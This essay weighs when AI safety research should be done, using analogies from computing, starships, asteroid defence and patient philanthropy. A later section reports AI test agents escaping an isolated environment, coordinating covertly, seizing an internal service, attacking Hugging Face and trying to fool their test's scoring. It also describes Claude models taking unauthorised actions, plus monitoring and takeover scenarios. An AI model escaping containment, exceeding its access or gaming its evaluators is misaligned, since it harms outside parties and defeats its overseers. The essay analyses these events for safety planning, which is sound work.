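The calculation assumes that the shower comes whether or not the owner does anything. If the water runs underground, the owner can watch the lawn all summer and still face even odds in October. Only a trial pit will help, and two person-days spent digging one in June may be worth more than the other forty-eight. Some knowledge about AI also comes only from trying things. One reader of Ord's essay compared research with modern software development, in which programmers try something, see how it works and then decide what to do next, because planning alone can't teach them the same things. Ord made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real.

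Option value is therefore a reason to avoid large commitments, and often a reason to run small experiments rather than do nothing. The most important experiments are those that AI companies may have no reason to run, such as tests of whether a system behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching.

### Better tools

The benefit of better tools is easiest to calculate for computing. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when an astronomer with a fixed budget should buy a computer. It was a half-serious paper that, by their own account, took two days to write, but the mathematics is sound. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Let W be the number of years a calculation would take on a computer bought today, and s the number of years the astronomer waits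 before buying one. The calculation is finished after

s + W · 2^(−s/1.5) years.

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month but shortens the calculation. For a long calculation, waiting a month at first saves more than a month of computing, but the saving shrinks with each further month. It falls to exactly one month when the calculation would take 1.5/ln 2 years, or about 2.2, on a new machine. The calculation should start then, or immediately if it would already take less time.

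| Length of the job on today's computer | Best wait | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | none | 2 years |
| 5 years | 1.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 10 years | 3.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 20 years | 4.8 years | 7.0 years |
| 100 years | 8.3 years | 10.5 years |

Misjudging the size of a problem does little harm, because a job twice as long takes only 18 months more. An astronomer who waits 3.3 years to start what looks like a ten-year job, and then finds that it is a twenty-year job, finishes after 7.6 years instead of the 7.0 possible with the best starting date. The starting date does not have to be exact either. With a ten-year job, any start between two and five years from now leads to a finish within about six months of the best possible date. An astronomer who did nothing for 9.9 years would still finish as early as one who began at once, but would have to do the whole calculation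 in the last five weeks, with no time to correct a mistake.

These results assume that the astronomer buys only one computer. If the astronomer starts today and moves the calculation to a new machine every year, the ten-year job takes 4.1 years. This is faster than the best plan that involves waiting, but it requires five computers instead of one. Better tools are a reason to delay work when people have to finish with the tools they started with or cannot afford to replace them, but research groups regularly replace their computers and software.

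#### Starships

Travellers cannot change a starship's engine halfway through a journey. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied the same reasoning to a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. He was concerned with what he called an incentive trap, in which nobody ever leaves because each generation expects a later, faster ship to overtake its own. In his example, as described by Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, the trip would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second. If the speed of ships doubles every century, travellers who wait 690 years can make the trip in 100 years and arrive 790 years from now.

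The travellers would do slightly better to leave earlier. According to the figures in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), they should wait about 635 years and travel for 145, for a total of 780. The astronomers' rule gives nearly the same travel time, 100/ln 2, or about 144 years. Once the journey is that short, waiting longer adds more time than a faster ship would save, so a ship that leaves then will not be overtaken.

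The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) describes a later calculation by the astrophysicist René Heller, who drew a curve of speeds from the first steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 spacecraft. Speeds on the curve rise by about 4.7% a year, doubling every fifteen years. At that rate, travellers should leave as soon as the journey takes about 22 years, not 145. Sceptical readers of the site pointed out that galloping horses and clipper ships were faster than the first trains, so the curve starts too low, and that spacecraft leaving the Earth have hardly become faster since the 1960s.

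Computing has a similar weakness. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the astronomers' calculation and adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation, which will fail at some point. An astronomer who waits can still finish sooner even if it fails early. If computers stop improving after two years, someone who still waits the full 3.3 years finishes the ten-year job in 7.3 years, including the wait, which is 2.7 years sooner than someone who began at once on the old machine.

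Faster computers shorten a fixed calculation much more than they improve an answer. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that steady improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration take exponentially more computing power. Each doubling of computing power halves the time needed to repeat last year's weather forecast, but improves the forecast by only a fixed amount. Researchers who need a better answer, rather than the same one sooner, therefore have less to gain from waiting 18 months.

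#### Who improves the tools

A commenter on Centauri Dreams recalled a calculation that took a $100,000 machine a year in 1982. His $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours, more than four thousand times faster. However, he had learned from writing and testing the program. He added that waiting for faster hardware made sense for him only because other people were building it. If every customer had waited, manufacturers would have had no sales to pay for the next generation of machines.

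Kennedy joined the same discussion to say that most participants had missed his point. He was describing growth across a whole economy, which he considered resilient and which produces inventions as it goes along. That assumption is reasonable for a single traveller, whose departure hardly affects the economy at home, but less so for everyone who would ever work on starship engines.

For AI safety researchers, the wait calculation applies to chips and general AI models, which will improve whatever the researchers do. It does not apply to methods for finding out what happens inside a model if AI companies have no reasons of their own to develop those methods. In that case, a wait of length s delays the finishing date by s.

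A project with a built-in delay can also use both parts of the rule. Suppose the ten years consist of a four-year trial, which no computer can shorten, followed by six years of calculation at today's speed. The researchers should begin the trial now and buy the computer when it ends. A new machine will then need eleven months for the calculation, so they will finish in just under five years.

### Money that grows

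Hanson also expected saved resources to increase. Suppose a sponsor receives 10 units of money a year for ten years. The sponsor can spend each payment as it arrives, or invest everything and spend it in the tenth year. At 5% a year the savings come to

10 · (1.05^10 − 1)/0.05 ≈ 126 units,

compared with 100 for the sponsor who spends as the money comes in. If only total effort mattered, the saver would get 26% more research.

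With crowding, a year's research is worth its budget raised to the power λ, the crowding exponent. Yearly spending then produces 10 · 10^λ, while the late push produces 126^λ. The push produces more only if

λ > ln 10 / ln 12.6 ≈ 0.91.

At λ = 0.75, yearly spending produces 56 and the push produces 38. At λ = 0.5, they produce 32 and 11. A return of 20% a year would turn the savings into 260 units and lower the break-even value of λ to 0.71, but few investors earn that much for a decade. Rises in researchers' pay also reduce how much research the savings can buy. If salaries rise by 3% a year, an investment that earns 5% buys only about 2% more research each year, and λ has to exceed 0.96 for the push to produce more than yearly spending.

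Interest alone is therefore a weak argument for a late push, since most of the published estimates of λ are below these values. Better knowledge can make up the difference. Let m be the value of a unit of research in the tenth year compared with one in any earlier year. The sponsor who spends steadily also works in the tenth year and benefits from the same knowledge, so the push comes out ahead only if

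m · 126^λ > 9 · 10^λ + m · 10^λ.

At λ = 0.5 this requires an m of about 3.5.

| λ | Value of final-year research needed at a 5% return | Needed at a 20% return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no increase | no increase |
| 0.75 | 1.6 times earlier research | no increase |
| 0.5 | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.4 | 5.1 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.25 | 10.2 times | 7.2 times |

Ord guesses that research done decades later may be worth more than ten times as much, which would be nearly enough even in the last row. But if a tenfold gain takes thirty years of steady learning, research in the tenth year is worth only about twice as much as in the first. At λ = 0.5, the sponsor who spends steadily then still achieves about twice as much as the one who saves.

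Instead of spending everything in a single year, which is the most extreme way of waiting, the sponsor could save for five years and then spend about 23 units a year for the other five. At λ = 0.5 and a 5% return, this beats steady spending once research in the second half is worth about twice as much as in the first. Crowding therefore penalizes a delay of a few years much less than leaving everything to the last year. If knowledge doesn't improve, the best plan at the same λ and return is to spend 6.4 units in the first year and raise the budget by about 10% every year, to 15.5 in the last. This plan produces only 1% more than spending the money as it comes in. With that much crowding, almost all the gain from waiting has to come from better knowledge and tools.

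### What people can save

People can save money but not working time, so Hanson's advice suits donors much better than researchers. Researchers who start early still give up the chance to work on something else. Hanson told AI Impacts that far too large a share of the people who think seriously about the future were focused on AI. He wanted them to spread out over other scenarios, roughly in proportion to how likely each one is, with some extra weight for extreme consequences.

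Dai doubted that saving made sense even for donors. He argued that there will be plenty of money for AI alignment once the warning signs become clear. A donor who has saved until then adds a little to a large pool, while turning money into qualified researchers is as hard as ever. When he wrote in 2019, funding was not the field's main constraint, and people more often said that the field lacked talent.

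The size of this effect depends on λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a field spends 100 units a year during ten quiet years. A donor who adds 10 units each year increases the field's total output by about 4.9. If the donor saves the money instead, and the savings have grown to 126 units when they join a pool of 10,000 at the alarm, they add about 0.6, an eighth as much. With a later pool of 1,000 units, they would add 1.9. At λ = 1, the size of the pool makes no difference, and the saved money adds 26% more than giving each year. Dai's objection is therefore strong only if research suffers from crowding and other people do pay for a large push.

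Hanson answered that the debate makes sense only if people can influence how something is allocated, whatever they call it: "If there's nothing to move, there's nothing to discuss." Dai clarified that he objected only to one particular move, from alignment research now to alignment research later. He thought that a donor might do better to give the money to another good cause today, and asked whether Hanson had a counterargument or a different suggestion.

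Hanson's reply defends choosing when to act, but it leaves open what a donor's savings would buy once everyone else is alarmed. A better answer might be that a donor can act faster than governments. They can take a year or more to agree on a budget, while a private fund could pay for the first projects within weeks of a warning sign, even if others still dispute it. Until the large funders arrive, total funding is small, so the saved money is worth much more than it will be afterwards.

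In the discussion of Ord's essay, one reader gave a seemingly similar reason to begin early: people who work before the field grows will do a larger fraction of the total. Another replied that if early researchers make the easy discoveries, their successors have to make the hard ones, so the two effects cancel out. In terms of the growth equation, the reply is right about β but does not address Dai's objection, which concerns λ.

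Besides money, Ord lists political influence, supporters and earning power as resources that keep their value while people learn, since people can turn them to whatever proves most important. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's recommendation that anyone who wants to spend money now should either save it for later or look for better ways to control existing organisations, for example with decision markets, in which people bet on what would follow from each possible choice. Such methods would be useful whatever form AI takes, provided that what works for controlling a company also works for an AI system. Hanson's critics doubt that it does.

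Waiting to warn the public would also preserve some credibility. Hanson worried that if many people sound the alarm long before the danger is acute, the public will learn to treat such warnings as fear-mongering and ignore them when they are justified. But if researchers say nothing in public, they will find it hard to recruit others to the field.

### Patient philanthropy

Trammell also made the most developed case for saving in general, in 2020 and 2021. He called it patient philanthropy, which means investing money to give it away later, possibly much later. Borrowers pay interest partly because most people would rather have things soon. A donor who cares as much about people a century from now as about people today earns that interest and loses nothing by waiting. At 5% a year above inflation, $1,000 grows to about $131,000 in a hundred years and to more than $17 million in two hundred.

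Most other donors are impatient, and so are governments. In Trammell's model, a patient donor who supports the same cause as an impatient one should invest while the impatient donor pays, then take over when the other fund has run down. How slowly a patient fund should spend depends on how fast extra spending loses its effect. In the simplest case, where each doubling of a year's budget adds the same amount of good, the best share to spend each year equals the rate at which the donor discounts the future. A donor who discounts it by 0.5% a year, to allow for the chance that some catastrophe leaves nobody to help, should spend 0.5% of the fund a year. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year. In 2021 Founders Pledge, a charity that advises wealthy donors, started a fund based on these ideas.

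The oldest objection is that a fund may not survive or may stop following its founder's wishes. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young tradesmen at 5% interest. He calculated that each gift would reach £131,000 after a century, when the cities could spend £100,000, and that the rest would grow to about £4 million over the next century. By 1990 the Boston fund held roughly $5 million and the Philadelphia fund about $2 million, less than he had planned but far more than he gave. It is unusual for funds to survive that long. If a fund has a 2% chance each year of losing everything to war, fraud or a new law, its chance of lasting a century is only about one in eight, and its expected growth over that century falls from 131-fold to 17-fold.

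Later trustees may also disagree with the plan. One participant in the starship discussion remarked that postponing a voyage until after one's death is not really long-term planning, because people not yet born will decide whether to go. The best opportunities may also disappear. If the world becomes richer and other donors deal with the cheapest problems first, the cost of doing the same amount of good could rise as fast as the fund grows. The benefits of gifts made today can grow too, when the gifts pay to cure a child who then works for fifty years or attract other donors to a cause.

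The main difficulty with waiting to work on a problem that has a deadline is that money may grow too slowly. At 5% a year, it grows by 63% in ten years and takes 47 years to grow tenfold. If human-level AI is a century or more away, as Hanson forecasts, a donor could expect a very large return from waiting. A donor who expects it within ten years could not, so the gains in knowledge and tools would have to be large enough to justify waiting on their own.

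The chance of missing the deadline reduces the return further. If a fund earns 5% a year, and there is a 0.5% chance each year that AI arrives before anyone has spent the money, the fund's expected value still grows by about 4.5% a year. If that chance is more than about 5%, the expected value falls each year the donor waits, unless a warning comes early enough for the donor to spend the money first.

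## Whether a warning would leave enough time

A saved fund is useful only if its owners can spend it before the deadline. The time to gather people and money (M) and the shortest time for the research (E) have to fit into the warning time (W), but this leaves out what happens between the first sign and the decision to act. Somebody has to recognise the sign, and the people who control the money have to agree on what it means. If recognition takes a time V and agreement a time G, the full condition is

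V + G + M + E ≤ W.

Suppose a sign appears five years before the deadline. If recognition takes six months, agreement a year, recruitment two years and the research one year, the push finishes with six months to spare. If governments take two years to agree instead of one, it finishes six months late, although the research is no harder.

The early stages of work on the atomic bomb took longer than the final push. Groves took charge 45 months after Hahn and Strassmann split uranium, and his team tested a bomb 34 months after that. Physicists spent part of the first period on research that the project needed, but they spent much of it persuading officials to take the idea seriously.

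Whether a warning leaves enough time depends on when people recognise the change, not only on how fast it happens. People can cope with a one-month change if they see it coming ten years ahead, but may be unable to cope with a thirty-year change that nobody recognises until year 28.

### Asteroids

Asteroid defence is an unusually clear case because astronomers can calculate the date of an impact and engineers know roughly how long a mission takes. NASA's DART spacecraft, the first to test deflection, hit the asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022, a little over five years after NASA approved the start of preliminary design. The collision changed the asteroid's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second.

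Such a small push can be enough if it comes early, since the asteroid drifts further from its old path every year. As a rough rule, a change in speed of Δv moves an asteroid by 3 · Δv · t after a time t. At 2.7 millimetres per second, it takes about 25 years to move one by the radius of the Earth. Ten such spacecraft would need only two and a half years. For an asteroid like Dimorphos and N spacecraft, the condition in years is therefore about

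5 + 25/N ≤ W.

One spacecraft needs thirty years of warning, while nine need about eight years. Within this range, more resources can replace time, as Hanson's first premise requires. With less than five years of warning, no number of spacecraft is enough unless they were built in advance. In a 2021 NASA exercise, specialists given six months' warning of an imaginary asteroid strike concluded that they could not launch a mission in time.

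The length of the warning depends on earlier spending. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people. Nobody had detected it beforehand. NASA estimates that about 25,000 near-Earth asteroids are at least 140 metres wide, and astronomers have found somewhat fewer than half of them. Finding an asteroid early may give decades of warning of an impact that would otherwise come with none, so it would make little sense to wait until an asteroid appears before spending money on telescopes.

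Astronomers have also shortened the time it takes to agree that a threat deserves attention, by setting a threshold in advance. An international network issues a formal notice when an asteroid more than ten metres wide has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth within twenty years. The asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed that threshold in January 2025, a month after its discovery and almost eight years before the possible impact. The estimated chance rose to about 3% in February, then fell almost to zero within days as new observations came in. AI has no such agreed threshold, and nobody can calculate when the danger would arrive.

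### Hanson's reasons to expect a long warning

Hanson thinks we will have plenty of warning before AI arrives because innovation consists mostly of small steps. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it takes a single breakthrough that is equally likely every year, it has a 5% chance of coming within ten years. If it takes a hundred steps averaging two years each, the total will probably fall within about twenty years of the average, and AI has practically no chance of arriving in the first ten years. Somebody who could count the steps would have about twenty years of warning when ten steps remained.

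He pointed AI Impacts to citations as evidence. The most cited papers in a field receive only a small fraction of all its citations, and he said this is true in every field, including mathematics. He also mentioned records of the best locomotive of each period, which show fairly smooth progress with a few larger jumps. But citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, which is different from how much it improves a machine.

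The larger difficulty is that small steps can follow each other quickly. If a richer field takes a step every ten weeks instead of every two years, the last ten steps give two years of warning instead of twenty. Hanson recalled an analysis showing that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was ahead of the trend over time but in line with the trend for its computing power. He took this as a sign of smooth progress. But a company that multiplies its computing power by ten in one year also moves ten times as far along that curve in that year, and people who need to prepare have to measure progress by elapsed time.

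Small changes can also have sudden effects once they cross a threshold, as in Hanson's own account of human evolution. He told AI Impacts that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains mainly through modest improvements in abilities such as imitation and control of sounds. Together, these improvements were enough for our ancestors to start accumulating culture, and humans then advanced far beyond other species. An observer who measured only the brains would have had little warning of this.

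#### Concrete designs

Hanson also doubts that early safety research is worth much, because engineers usually need a specific design before they can find its faults. The designers of a nuclear power station go through the plans asking what would happen if this pipe burst or that strut broke, and then if both did. They cannot do this with an abstract idea of a power station. With cars, people waited for crashes and learned from them. He thinks perhaps ten to a hundred people are enough to consider in general terms what might go wrong with AI, and that nearly all the eventual work will deal with faults in real systems.

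Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) applies this to loss of control. It describes a future in which many competing suppliers sell AI systems, the systems' abilities grow no faster than customers can put them to use, and people deal with most problems as they appear. If an AI scheduler stopped sending taxis to passengers, the taxi firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but owners already have methods for dealing with managers who stop obeying them. Hanson sees little reason for one firm to worry about another losing control of its AI if the other has enough insurance to pay for the harm. He makes an exception for foom, but asks why people who reject foom still want early work on control.

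He based his 2019 forecast of at least a century to human-level AI on asking experienced researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years and extending that pace. He distrusted surveys in which researchers gave forty or fifty years, because the answers depended on the wording. In one survey of 352 researchers, the combined forecast gave an even chance that within 44 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The figure for every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, was 121 years. Part of the gap may come from the survey's design, since the researchers asked about every occupation had first answered questions about a series of separate ones.

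Seven years is too short to prove a forecast of a century wrong, but its method has a weakness because it relies on progress continuing at the old pace, with similar tools and funding. Someone extrapolating from the previous twenty years of progress on Bloom's chosen Erdős conjectures would not have expected 17 solutions in about two months, though mathematics is only one part of human-level AI.

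### Urgency without foom

Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* answers Hanson's question with four ways a gradual change could still leave too little time.

1. Property rights may not survive when AI systems are far more capable than people, even if no single system takes over.
2. Systems with human values and reliable controls may cost much more to design and run. If the first human-level systems lack them, safer ones may never catch up.
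3. AI systems may take control of the economy at a pace that is slow for them but quick for people.
4. When human-level systems make the difficulty of alignment obvious, superhuman ones may follow soon after, and they could manipulate what people believe and value.

The first reason makes failure worse but does not change the date by which people have to act. The second makes that date earlier, so that it falls when companies first put human-level systems to use rather than when AI systems hold most of the power. Research that finishes between those two points is too late, even though nothing dramatic has happened yet. The third reason shortens W. If AI systems control 1% of an economy and their share doubles every year, they control more than half of it in under six years, which leaves little time for research that requires many steps in sequence. If the fourth is right, a late push could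 fail when people have to agree on it, because those judging the warning would no longer be thinking for themselves.

In response to the second reason, one commenter argued that an uncontrollable system is useless, so developers will have to solve at least the easier part of the control problem to sell their products. This is a fair reply for failures that customers notice, but it is less reassuring about systems that do what customers want until they have a reason not to.

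Another commenter trusted people in the AI industry to notice problems and start work in time, as people in other industries do. Someone else pointed out that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already noticed a problem and started work. If their concern was not the sign Hanson was waiting for, it was unclear what would be, short of a superhuman system openly trying to take over.

Dai's suggestion that the signs had already come depended partly on forecasts. He cited an interview in which Christiano gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and 35% within twenty. Hanson called these numbers "crazy extreme" and offered to bet against them. Dai did not defend them and admitted that he knew of no really good argument that AGI would come within a few decades. But he asked Hanson what probability would be high enough to justify substantial work. This was a better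 question than whether the forecast was right, because people who disagree about the forecast could still agree in advance on when to act. Hanson gave no number in the thread.

### Whether people would agree on a sign

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that people will never agree on such a sign until it is too late. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students who were alone responded, compared with only a tenth of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Students in the second group looked to the others to find out whether there was an emergency, and the others seemed calm.

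Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm bell, which usually means a drill or a fault. People leave when the bell rings because they know everyone else has heard it too, so they won't look foolish. Yudkowsky expected AI to provide plenty of evidence but no shared signal like the bell. In this report's terms, he thought V might be short for a few people, but G would last almost until the end.

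Yudkowsky supported this with two experts who misjudged their own fields. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he supervised the first one. Yudkowsky argued that if the people closest to the work could not predict these advances, outsiders had even less chance. He also thought that AI researchers estimated how far away AGI was by how hard their work felt with current tools. Informal answers he collected suggested that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

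Two examples of late recognition cannot show how common it is. Hanson listed cases of the opposite error, earlier booms in which impressive demonstrations convinced people that human-level AI was near. Both lists are selective, but together they suggest that experts' impressions are a poor sign of whether an advance is near or far. Hanson concluded that people should wait for a better sign, while Yudkowsky doubted that one would come.

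At a conference where a panel agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing that AI would certainly not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist named a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60%. They reached about 90% in 2019, so the prediction was roughly right but would have been badly wrong if it had covered three years.

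*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as tasks that people once expected to signal the approach of AGI. Machines have now done them all, and few people took any of them as the sign. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed a similar set of "canaries", whose collapse would show that it was time to worry. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that canaries help only if there is ample time between their collapse and AGI. Even an unmistakable sign fails the condition if W is too short.

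One reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. This suggests choosing a sign in advance and rehearsing the response, as astronomers have done with their 1% threshold. Institutions would have to keep to the plan, and Yudkowsky thought they would not, because a society that does nothing about a danger thirty years away will probably mishandle the same danger five years away. The COVID-19 vaccines count partly against him, since governments that had neglected pandemic preparation still paid for vaccines within months, although people were already dying in large numbers by then.

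### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident is useful here because investigators later reconstructed when people saw warning signs and how they responded. The table is based on OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
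|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that ended it |
| 27 June | An alert, which they traced to agents in a security test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Shut the service down; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
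| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Investigated |
| 20 July | Evidence linking their agents to the break-in | Stopped the test and began containment |
| 25 July | More results from the investigation | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

About eight weeks passed from the first observation until OpenAI made the link with the break-in. OpenAI then began containment within hours and shut the model down completely within five days. The worst of the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, so a decision to stop the test on 27 June, two weeks earlier, might have prevented it.

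On that day the responders already knew that agents were using an improvised message board, but according to the report, the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand its significance. In this case the delay was in agreeing on what the facts meant, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". The right alert is easy to pick out in hindsight, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

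The intrusion also bears on Hanson's example of a taxi firm, which would quickly notice a disobedient system and replace it. OpenAI took a week after the attack to learn what its agents had done. The victim, Hugging Face, noticed first, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face had already begun containment when the two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face also had no part in the test. Insurance could pay for its losses this time, but would be less useful if the damage were too large for anyone to pay.

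Other details fit Hanson's view better. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that studied the agents' records, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents were not attempting anything like a coup. As Hanson had expected, a serious problem appeared on a limited scale before it appeared on a catastrophic one, and it gave researchers a real failure to study.

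It did not come from the kind of data he had proposed to track, though. He had suggested to AI Impacts that people set up a tracking system, and mentioned American records that rate how automated about 800 kinds of jobs are. Those ratings could not have reflected the main model in the July attack, because OpenAI had built it for internal research and never meant to release it. A tracking system that depends on economic data will miss dangers that arise before a product goes on sale.

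#### What the companies paused

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response up to 18 August. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that date. Early tests had also contributed to the decision, because they suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyberattack risk on the company's own scale.

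OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system to recognise the next incident sooner, and estimated that it would need roughly 20% as much computing power as the systems it monitors. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

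In late July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company stopped outside security tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

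Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, researchers who normally train new models took on safeguard work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* dates the start of the moves to early April, around the time the company decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because of what it could do in cyberattacks. So the company reassigned a large group of people because of a capability it had found in its own tests, months before the July attack, when the public first had an accident to react to.

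This partly supports Hanson's fourth premise, that people can move large resources when the signs appear. M was short because Anthropic already employed the engineers, who knew its systems and had skills close to those needed for security work. Finding 150 people who could work on the theory of alignment would take much longer, and a company cannot get them by closing a product team.

Voluntary responses also depend on what competitors do. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, a threshold agreed in advance like those astronomers use. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while careless ones went ahead. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports this and OpenAI's decision in August to slow down without any such promise.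 In its post of 31 August, Anthropic called for a way for the whole industry to slow down together, which would require companies to agree with each other as well as internally.

Both companies responded within days or weeks once they had accepted a warning sign, and most of what they did was security engineering they already knew how to do. Whether the warning came early enough depends on the deadline and on how long the remaining research takes, and nobody knows either. If the deadline is ten years away, the eight weeks OpenAI lost hardly matter for work that a large team can finish in three years. But if alignment needs one of Soares's 25-year chains of sequential research, that research would finish fifteen years after the deadline even with a perfect response on 26 May.

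## Leaving the work to future AI researchers

Those fifteen years are based on people doing the research. Many people who now favour postponing most safety work expect AI systems to do it, in far greater numbers than human researchers and perhaps much faster. Hanson did not rely on this in 2019, when he thought human-level AI was still far off. People who expect human-level AI soon can use this newer argument, because a year or two of AI labour might achieve more than everything people could do before then.

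OpenAI adopted a version of this approach in July 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, covers the plan. A team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever gave itself four years to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The team would first build an AI alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and Leike moved to Anthropic, but he kept the idea. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post from January 2026, he wrote that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He argues that if developers can trust systems slightly weaker than superintelligence, those systems could put thousands of researcher-years into the problem within months.

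The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the reasoning behind such plans in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He uses the term "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product") for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the AI researcher first and finish with its help. Carlsmith thinks this route is probably much easier. He admits that others may disagree, because most of the difficulty could lie in making the first AI researcher trustworthy, which would leave little work to hand over to it.

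The argument also changes the case for saving money. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation about unfinished research, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. They think a donor who invests in anticipation of it could plausibly multiply the money 10 to 100 times before spending it. Returns that high would answer the objection that savings grow slowly, at 5% a year. But the donor has to pick the right investments before other investors recognize them, and then spend the money in time.

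AI labour would shorten recruitment too. Someone who would need two years to recruit 1,000 researchers could start 1,000 copies of an AI system in a day, given enough chips. But after an alarm, everyone else might want the same chips.

### More copies or faster copies

Running more copies of an AI researcher or running each copy faster produces more research per day, but only running them faster shortens a chain of steps. In Soares's example, 1,000 researcher-years of work included four chains of 25 years each. Each of the three workforces below can do 1,000 researcher-years of thinking in a year. The last column assumes that experiments take up five of the 25 years in each chain, and that they take the same time however fast the researcher thinks.

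| AI researchers | Speed compared with a person | Shortest time for the project | Shortest time with five years of experiments in each chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | the same | 25 years | 25 years |
| 100 | 10 times | 2.5 years | 7 years |
| 10 | 100 times | 1 year | 5.2 years |

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, measures copies and speed on one scale, which he calls "parallelism-adjusted labor". He guessed that the quality-adjusted workforce developing language models was doubling every year. He used a crowding exponent of 0.7 from an earlier model, which makes a doubled workforce equivalent to the old one working 1.6 times as fast. On this scale, a thousand times as many copies equal a 126-fold increase in speed.

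A shortage of chips for experiments reduces the gain. Greenblatt guessed, partly from informal polls, that AI developers with a tenth of their computing power would progress about 2.5 times more slowly. If doubling both labour and computing power doubles the rate of progress, this guess implies that the rate rises with labour to the power 0.6. With a fixed supply of chips, research would then be 18 times faster with a thousand times as many copies, or 63 times faster if the copies instead ran a thousand times faster. Theoretical safety work needs fewer chips than AI development, so its gain could be larger. But the formula doesn't include a minimum time for serial steps or a limit, like Trammell's, on how many researchers can usefully work together, so 18 may be too high for work with long chains of serial steps.

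AI researchers could also find experiments that need fewer chips. The forum post *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* suggests spending a great deal of AI labour on this. For instance, an AI researcher might replace an experiment with one on a model a hundred times cheaper to run than the researcher. A large share of future experiments might then use models about as capable as today's. If so, what people learn about today's models will stay useful for longer than it seems.

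### Adding to human work or multiplying it

The value of early human work depends on how it combines with later AI labour. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two models. In the additive model, alignment requires a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or machines do it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AIs' research, so its value depends on how well people understand the subject.

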